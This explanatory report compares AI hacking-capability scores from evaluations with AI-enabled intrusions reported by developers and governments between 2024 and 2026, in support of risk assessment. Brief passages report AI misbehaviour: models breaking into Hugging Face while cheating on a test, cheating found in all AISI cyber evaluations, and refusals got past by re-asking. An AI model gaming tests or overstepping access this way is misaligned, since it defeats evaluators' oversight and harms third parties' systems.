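# Checking AI cyber capability scores against real AI-enabled intrusions

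## What checking a capability score against real attacks involves

AI developers and government institutes test how well AI models can hack, and they use the results to estimate how much damage a model could do if misused. These controlled tests are called capability evaluations, and a result, such as the share of hacking tasks a model solved, is called a capability score. Attackers have used AI models against real computer systems since 2023, and enough of these attacks are now known to check whether they are consistent with test results indicating that a model can or cannot hack.

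The answer matters because scores inform decisions about whether to release a model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), for instance, recommends hacking exercises to determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, such as the ability to devise new attacks that a skilled human attacker would recognise as effective. A developer that trusts a misleading score may release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless one.

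### Tests, intrusions and threat reports

In the simplest evaluations, a model answers multiple-choice questions about security. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a small system that the testers have prepared and find a hidden string of text, the flag. The most demanding tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

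A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command. A score therefore describes a model together with one scaffold, and attackers may build a better one, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that reportedly showed more hacking ability after outsiders added scaffolding than testers had found before release.

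Capability scores are compared with intrusions. The US standards agency NIST defines an intrusion in its glossary as a security incident in which someone gains, or tries to gain, access to a system without authorisation. A narrower definition is more useful for checking scores, because a failed attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do. Here, an AI-enabled intrusion means unauthorised access to a real computer system in which an AI model did or assisted with part of the work.

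Security specialists describe intrusions using terms from ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue separates tactics, the attacker's aims at each point, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks in the October release. That release also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the catalogue's campaigns.

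An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how the stages fit together. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to ordinary penetration-testing tools. The agent scanned the targets' internet-facing services (reconnaissance) and exploited a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the network behind it (initial access). Inside, it looked for databases and administration portals (discovery), harvested keys and access tokens (credential access), and used them to reach other machines (lateral movement). It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records (collection). Finally, a human directed the download of the data to the attackers' own machine (exfiltration).

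Outsiders know about that campaign from threat reports, which are published accounts of malicious activity that a developer or security firm has found. Developers can draw on usage logs, their records of what users asked the models to do, which is why the account above is so detailed. Cases can also be selected for the detail available, as when Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because the evidence on them was rich enough to map onto ATT&CK. Some threat reports cover more than the developer's own products. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

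Governments also report incidents. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Swiss authorities have confirmed their first five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded. These figures don't establish an 80 percent success rate, because failed attacks are easier to overlook than breaches. Anyone checking a capability score has to compare it with records like these, whatever their source.

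### The chain from score to harm

A high score is several steps away from a victim. For harm to come about through an attacker's use of a model, five things have to hold:

1. The model can do the task.
2. Attackers can get the model.
3. They choose to use it.
4. The attack succeeds.
5. Harm follows.

A capability score measures whether the model can do the task under test conditions. A cyber range also gives some indication of whether an attack would succeed, though only against a simulated target. A score contains no information about access, choice or harm. Companies are aware of this gap. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that several companies practise threat modelling, which means mapping the routes by which particular attackers could get from an AI model to a harmful outcome. This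 helps the companies choose what to test, but the score still doesn't measure the whole route.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda make the same point in terms of ordinary risk assessment, which involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, and testing it supplies part of the frequency estimate. The rest of the assessment needs other evidence. Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks that use the model, times the share that succeed, times the average damage of a successful attack. Attacks that use a higher-scoring model may succeed more often, but expected harm is still zero if no attacks use it.

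Limits on access can keep that number low for a long time. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (July 2026), the research group Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting the hacking abilities of their strongest models to approved users. No open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run out of its developer's view, had yet caught up. Epoch AI expected that the restricted models had so far helped defenders more than attackers, even though their scores were well above the earlier trend.

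Attackers do not necessarily want every tool they can get. Lukošiūtė and Swanda name four things that would make a tool attractive to them: lower costs, the chance to hit many victims at once, ease of use for people with little skill, and better odds of evading defences. AI-written phishing emails seemed to offer all four after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. If losing free domains reduced phishing that much, the work of writing emails had probably never limited it.

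Tests of how convincingly a model writes may also measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a score from such a test is doubtful evidence even for the link it is supposed to cover.

The last link, from a successful attack to harm, involves uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than without it. If a skilled group uses a model to break into a company it would have broken into anyway, the attack causes harm, but the model has contributed little except perhaps speed. Researchers measure uplift by comparing two groups on the same task, one with a model and one with only, for example, an internet connection. Real intrusions have no such comparison group. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues remain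 uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, even though they find strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in their operations.

An AI model can also break into systems without any outside attacker obtaining it or choosing to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Incidents of this type depend on the model's capability and its own conduct rather than on an attacker's access and choices, so restricting who may use a model offers much less protection against them.

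### Predictive validity

Checking a capability score against real attacks tests its predictive validity, the term psychologists and education researchers use for how well a test score forecasts the real outcome it stands for. A college, for example, can compare its students' entrance scores with their grades a year later.

In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) compared students' scores on the SAT, a standard admission test, with their first-year grades at several of the most selective American colleges. Students with the top score of 1600 earned grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students from similar backgrounds who had scored 1200. A gap of comparable size in high school grades predicted a difference of less than 0.1. The researchers needed the college grades to find out which measure predicted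 better. Even so, test scores alone accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in first-year grades.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where predictive validity means that a score predicts how a system performs in real use. In the admissions study, Friedman and colleagues could match each student's score to that student's grades. Such matching is harder for hacking because public accounts of attacks often leave out which model the attackers used, so there is no score to match. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of reported attacks, names the model in 119 of its 289 cases.

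The other difficulty, which colleges also face, is that outcomes are visible for only part of the range of scores. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it can make a good test look weak. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can observe grades only for students who enrolled. Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done, and students admitted despite low scores presumably had some other strength. With AI models, the missing part tends to be the top. While developers keep their highest-scoring models from the public, outsiders see only what attackers do with weaker ones. A weak relation between scores and attacks among those models would be little evidence of what would happen if the strongest were released.

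### Three claims and what would refute them

A score can support claims of quite different strength, and real events bear on each of them differently.

A developer might conclude from a low score that its model cannot do something, such as carry an attack from the first scan to the stolen data without human help. One well-documented intrusion in which that model did so would refute the claim, because "cannot" covers every attempt by anyone with any scaffold. A low score shows only that the testers failed to get the model to do it, and more effort might have changed their result. On the AI Security Institute's two ranges, performance kept rising as models got more computing power per attempt, with no plateau observed.

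For an intrusion to count as well-documented, the record has to identify the model and separate its work from that of its operators. The GTG-1002 campaign refutes the claim that Claude could not steal credentials and use them to move through a live network. It does not refute the claim that Claude needed people to complete the operation, because people set the operation's direction and took charge of the final download. The dates of the claim and the intrusion also matter. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and by July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Because those models were newer, the break-in does not show that the statement was false in February, but it does show how quickly such a statement can become outdated.

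The claim that a model can do X is much harder to refute with real-world events. If a locksmith picks a lock in thirty seconds, a year without burglaries on the street doesn't show that the lock can't be picked. Similarly, an absence of intrusions doesn't refute a high score, because the developer may have withheld the model, attackers may have been satisfied with their old tools, defenders may have stopped them, or a break-in may have gone unreported.

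A record of real attempts could count against a claim that a model can carry out an attack. If usage logs showed attackers repeatedly using the model against systems like those in the test, and the model failing where its score implied success, that would cast doubt on the score. Until such a record exists, the claim should cover only the conditions tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its test ranges imposed no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the institute declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A failed attack on a closely monitored bank would therefore not contradict that result.

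Another claim is that attacks will grow as scores grow. This forecast covers the whole chain and is the one policymakers most need. No single intrusion can confirm or refute it. Evidence against it would be several years in which scores rose, attackers had access to the models, and attacks of the relevant type stayed level. The phishing figures for 2023 point that way, but they cover only one type of attack and one year, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. Slow adoption could explain any flat year, so the forecast should include a date by which the growth is expected. A rising count alone would not confirm the forecast, because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, an increase in observed attacks may come from AI assistance or from better detection.

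All of these checks need real attacks to compare scores with, and many have been reported in cyber risk. *AI Hacking Incidents* had collected its 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026. Biological risk estimates also rely on test scores, but there are almost no attacks to compare them with, so researchers often have to use harmless laboratory tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones.

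## What controlled tests said AI models could do

In early 2024, the best AI models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2026. By September 2026, a model had broken into a current web browser in a laboratory without human guidance. Tests run between those dates differ a good deal in design, and so do the conclusions testers drew from them about real attacks.

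### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), published by Google DeepMind in March 2025, describes tests based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Google's threat analysts had catalogued these attempts from more than 20 countries. In many of the examples the paper lists, people wanted modest help, such as research on a target's infrastructure, more persuasive text for fraudulent business emails, code to add encryption to malware, or a way to automate copying data out of Gmail accounts they had already broken into.

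The researchers drew up seven typical attack chains from these records, public incident databases and expert advice. The chains include phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. They looked in each chain for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers have traditionally needed a lot of time, labour or expertise, or have struggled to repeat an attack against many targets. A model that makes one of these stages easy could change how many attacks take place, but help with a stage that was already easy would make little difference.

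The researchers and several outside organisations then wrote 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. They avoided published challenges because their solutions may have been in a model's training data. In some challenges the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service. Others required it to work without setting off detection software, or to reach a goal across several connected machines. The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and let it run at most 30 commands per attempt.

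The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. However, the paper's list of solved challenges includes one marked hard, with a success rate of 10 percent, so this breakdown may be off by one. The model succeeded in 209 of its 1,270 attempts, or 16 percent. The number of challenges solved matters for attackers who can easily retry, since they need only one success, but the success rate matters for attackers whom a single failure would expose.

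Results also varied by skill. The model solved 40 percent of the challenges on evading detection and attribution, 30 percent on developing malware, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did comparatively well on evasion because those tasks rarely required a long series of error-free commands. On other tasks, the model often got command syntax wrong or used options that did not exist. When a standard attack failed, it sometimes kept trying small variations of it.

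Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills for real-world operations and was "therefore incapable" of carrying out an attack from end to end or of significantly assisting a high-impact one. They thought AI was so far giving attackers more speed and scale without changing what they could do. The scores support the claim about end-to-end attacks better than the claim about assistance. A model that solves almost a third of the malware challenges might be of real use to a skilled attacker who does the rest by hand, and real attackers don't face the test's limit of 30 commands.

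Rodriguez and colleagues used records of 12,000 real cases of misuse to decide what to test, but they did not compare the model's scores with the outcome of any attack. Their test is like a driving test built around the manoeuvres that most often go wrong in crash reports. It covers relevant skills, but nobody knows yet whether it predicts real outcomes. Checking that would mean testing several models and recording how attackers fared with each, and Rodriguez and colleagues tested only one model.

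The records are also a limited guide to what to test. Google's analysts worked from Gemini activity they could tie to known hacking groups, so they would have missed groups they had not identified. The requests also reflect what the models of the time were useful for. Attackers with a better model may use it quite differently, as GTG-1002 did later in 2025 when it had Claude Code carry out most stages of an intrusion.

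### The rise on Cybench

Google DeepMind's result covers one model at one time, but Cybench, a public benchmark, has scores going back to 2024. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. Scores rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, often for their developers. Most models scored below 25 percent through the end of 2024, and the steep climb began in the second half of 2025.

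Because Cybench is public, models may have been trained on some of its solutions, a problem called contamination. Some of the older scores have already been adjusted downward for this. Irregular also has private tasks that models are unlikely to have seen, and on the hardest of these the leading models went from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 percent by late autumn. Memorised solutions can hardly explain that gain, so much of the rise on Cybench probably reflects real improvement. Scaffolds also improved over the same period, so the models account for only part of it.

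Irregular nevertheless concluded that models could not yet carry out an intrusion without people. They could choose the next command well but were poor at strategy. During long operations, they lost track of the network's layout and what they had already tried, and they did not reliably change course when an approach failed. If Irregular was right, an attacker in late 2025 could give a model many of the difficult parts of an attack, but a person still had to set the goals and correct the model's mistakes.

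### AISI's simulated networks

Capture-the-flag tasks give little indication of whether a model can sustain a long attack, so AISI built cyber ranges to test this. The best known, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines split into four segments. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. It has standard hacking tools and a simple scaffold. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It allowed the models up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

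In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI did not make a stronger claim, partly because the test ranges had no active defenders.

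AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", the range with an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The April version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office network, so its failure there showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The two versions scored rather differently, so an incident report that names only "Mythos Preview" doesn't give enough information to match the attack to the right score.

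OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so the jump was not limited to Anthropic's models. AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, scores will keep rising even if no developer tries to improve its models' hacking.

By the summer, it was no longer unusual for a model to finish the range. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that four publicly released closed models had done so, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The most capable American models now reached step 28.5 on average. The testers had disabled these models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so members of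 the public would have had more trouble getting the same results. Epoch AI wrote in July that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over the simulated network.

As of 25 November 2026, no post listed on AISI's blog announced range results for a model released that autumn, so the record for those models has to come from other tests.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Developers and institutes use different tests, which makes it hard to compare models or draw a single trend. So Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including Cybench and the AISI ranges, into an index called the Cyber-ECI.

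CAISI publishes a similar index based on item response theory, the statistical method behind many school examinations. The method estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together, so CAISI can compare two models that did not take all the same tests. A gain of 400 points on the index multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher would be expected to solve it ten times out of eleven.

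Epoch AI plotted its own index against the dates of the models and fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, saying that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that the two models were not equal. Some comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Even if the scores had matched, the sceptics' argument would have been weak, because GPT-5.5 had been out for only about two months and its public version had safeguards that testers switch off.

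The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance at that. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme to give defenders access to the model included up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned.

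Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like these became widely available, vendors would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### What a saturated test can no longer forecast

A test is saturated when the best models score close to its maximum. Hacking tests have saturated quickly. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, 2026).

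Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached the limit of what AISI's narrow tasks, which test single skills, can measure. AISI rates each task by the time a human expert needs, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

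AISI limited these models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. Without that cap, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a figure. The capped results allow comparisons between models over time, but they understate what an attacker could do with the same model and more tokens.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that testers can still use saturated tests to confirm that a model has reached a certain level, to check whether a new version has got worse, and to compare smaller models. These tests are little help in forecasting what the strongest models will do in attackers' hands. Once every new model solves nearly every task, the scores vary too little to predict whether attacks will increase.

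Worse, a saturated test could mislead. A model that can only just complete the hardest task and one that could do far harder work both score 100 percent. If attacks then rose, an analyst might conclude from the flat scores that growing capability had nothing to do with the rise.

Older public tests are also more exposed to contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing document released with the model, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw described to it, recalled a different published flaw, and broke in through that one. An attacker could do the same to a computer without the latest update, so the result has some bearing on risk, but it is poor evidence that the model can find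 a way into software with no published flaws.

Cheating can raise scores as well. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The scores of autumn 2026

OpenAI has retired its older capture-the-flag set and added tasks based on flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Irregular's FrontierCyber departs further from the traditional format by testing models on real phones, databases and other products in which nobody has planted a flaw. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, but no hint of how to reach it.

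Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on this test, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its solutions used zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. On a separate benchmark of long, multi-stage attacks, its success rate was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It hardly improved at evading detection, succeeding 52 percent of the time compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

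On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. By the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI had decided that it met the threshold. A model reaches this level if it can develop working zero-day attacks against many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

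In some of the tests OpenAI used as evidence, its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra try the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

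It is unclear how this fits with Irregular's finding. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", or the difference may come from effort, since OpenAI ran the model at a very high reasoning setting with up to 64 subagents (additional copies working on parts of the task). For a comparison with real attacks, the browser result is more troubling, because a determined attacker with access to the model could also run it for two days.

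### How far open-weight models lag behind

The highest scores all belong to closed models, whose developers can monitor and ban users. How soon open-weight models match those scores therefore affects when the scores become relevant to attacks that no developer can see.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the cyber ranges, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the range comparison weaker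 evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at a range using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than the others, but at that price an attacker could afford many attempts. It refused a few of AISI's narrow tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

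AISI acknowledges that the estimate does not settle how quickly open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, because the closed models in the comparison came out before that jump. Early evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it open-weight by the end of the month. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model, but on average it reached only step 17. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from its single completion of The Last Ones that Kimi K3, too, could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when given access.

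The table sets out what an attacker with access to each model could have done if the testers' conclusions were right.

| Date | Result | What it implied attackers could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Most models below 25% on Cybench | Get help with simple tasks |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) solves 12 of 50 Google DeepMind challenges | Work faster and on a larger scale, with little help for high-impact attacks |
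| November 2025 | Best Cybench score at 82% | Delegate difficult parts of an attack, with a person directing |
| April to July 2026 | Closed models finish The Last Ones, at first in 3 and later in up to 7 of 10 attempts | Have a model take over a small, weakly defended network once inside |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 finishes The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts | Do the same less reliably, and out of the developer's view once the model is open-weight |
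| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra solves 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and breaks into a current browser | Find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used products; OpenAI and Irregular differ on hardened targets |

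## What developers' threat reports show

If testers were right about what attackers could do with each model, some attackers should have started doing it. Developers are well placed to notice because they have usage logs. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI saw attackers getting modest help with ordinary tasks. By November 2026, Google believed that hackers had used AI to run an attack with no human involved at any stage.

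### From usage logs to a published case

Some investigations begin with a known hacking group. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes the work behind OpenAI's first public threat report. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups and knew some of the servers and online identities they used. It passed activity collected from this infrastructure to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its platform and closed the accounts it tied to the groups.

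This approach can't find attackers whom nobody is tracking, so developers also search their logs directly. Guru and colleagues found the 832 accounts in their study through automated safeguards and Anthropic's threat intelligence team. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that flag requests likely to break the company's rules.

A flagged request often proves little by itself, because security professionals and criminals ask for many of the same things. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had posed as a security researcher trying out a hacking tool. Investigators therefore look at how an account behaves over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges. The company's investigators also use its models to follow leads and work out what users are ultimately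 trying to do, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

Google also has evidence from Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for the victims, and can sometimes see both a request and the attack that followed. For example, a group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Links like this show that a request led to a real attack, though Google did not report whether the phishing worked.

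Developers then choose which cases to publish. Microsoft called its 2024 cases a sample, picked to illustrate the techniques it thought the industry most needed to track. OpenAI promised to tell the public about misuse by state-linked groups "when warranted". Anthropic's study left out banned accounts whose records had too little information to classify them. Readers can't use the published cases to estimate how common misuse is without knowing how many cases developers left out.

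### Limited help, from 2024 to October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI's February 2024 reports covered five groups linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, asked about a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool and drafted text probably meant for phishing emails. Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, tried to get help with code that would escape detection. Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, researched satellites and radar. Microsoft found no significant attacks using the models it monitored and no "particularly novel or unique" AI-enabled techniques.

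Fortune (2024) quoted Amit Yoran, head of the security firm Tenable, as saying that "of course" bad actors were using language models.

OpenAI judged the five groups' activity to be consistent with an earlier finding about GPT-4. Outside experts who helped OpenAI test the model had found that it offered only limited help with malicious hacking beyond what public tools without AI already provided.

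The agreement only weakly supports the test, however, because the groups mostly wanted translation, research and basic programming, and hardly attempted the tasks on which a more capable model would have stood out. Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because usage logs, unlike many tests, record what people got from a model with its safeguards on. Microsoft noted that the model had refused to help Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese group, with code that might have been malicious.

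Developers' published conclusions changed little for more than a year and a half. In January 2025, Google found that attackers were using Gemini to be more productive but had not gained new capabilities from it. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and influence operations. It concluded that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to move faster.

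Cybench scores were also low for most of this period. They began climbing steeply only a few months before October 2025, so OpenAI's conclusion that month did not yet reflect the rise.

### Agents in attacks, from November 2025

A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time and had deployed new kinds of malware that used AI while running. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign the same month. These changes came as scores rose, with the best Cybench result reaching 82 percent in November. They also fit Irregular's conclusion from that autumn that models could do difficult parts of an attack but still needed people to direct them.

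Google Threat Intelligence Group was more cautious in its next report, in February 2026, writing that it had not seen state-backed groups gain breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. One of its examples shows how attackers could have new kinds of malware without such a breakthrough. While running, a program called HONESTCUE requests source code from Gemini and compiles it in memory, leaving no file on the disk for security software to find. Google suspected that the program came from one person or a small group with modest skills who were still testing the idea.

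By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were moving towards using AI on an industrial scale. The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that attacks on them worked. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against a Japanese technology company. Google also identified, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, although an attacker still needed a valid password. Google alerted the vendor and may have prevented the planned attacks.

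These findings came well after scores rose on Cybench but at about the same time as a model first completed a cyber range. Google's report covered activity since February, and AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range, The Last Ones. Anthropic was restricting access to that model, so its score is probably weak evidence about the tools used in the cases Google reported.

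In September, Google described criminals who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal credentials from others. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) identifies the group as TeamPCP. The group planned, built and launched the operation in under six hours, using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for AI agents. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the agents managed scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without constant human input, and the operation compromised thousands of credentials. The techniques were old, and Google attached more importance to how quickly and independently the agents combined them. Google had still not seen an attacker use an autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets from start to finish.

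The attack that Google believes AI ran on its own came ten weeks later. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". The system watches widely used software for security updates, compares the code before and after each one to infer what the flaw was, then writes an exploit and runs it. Data on one of the attackers' servers indicated that they had targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education.

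This is a large step in autonomy, but not quite what Google had found missing in September, because a flaw that the vendor has just patched is no longer a zero-day. The victims are those who have not yet installed the update. Turning a known flaw into a working attack is closer to the skill that Epoch AI's index mostly measures. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) likewise notes that exposed credentials and unpatched bugs remain the best ways into a company's systems.

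The attackers' tools also left plenty of traces for investigators. Irregular's tests had pointed to a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, though much better at most other things. But the attackers may not have used Astra, or may have preferred speed to stealth.

Automated attack attempts can also increase without a matching rise in successful ones. After the vendor patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

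Closed models had finished a cyber range at least seven months before Google reported a fully automated attack. The real delay may have been shorter. Months can pass between an attack and a report, so publication dates tend to make attackers look slower to use new capabilities than they were. Google first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025 and described it in February 2026. TeamPCP's operation took place between April and June 2026, and Google reported it in September.

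### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

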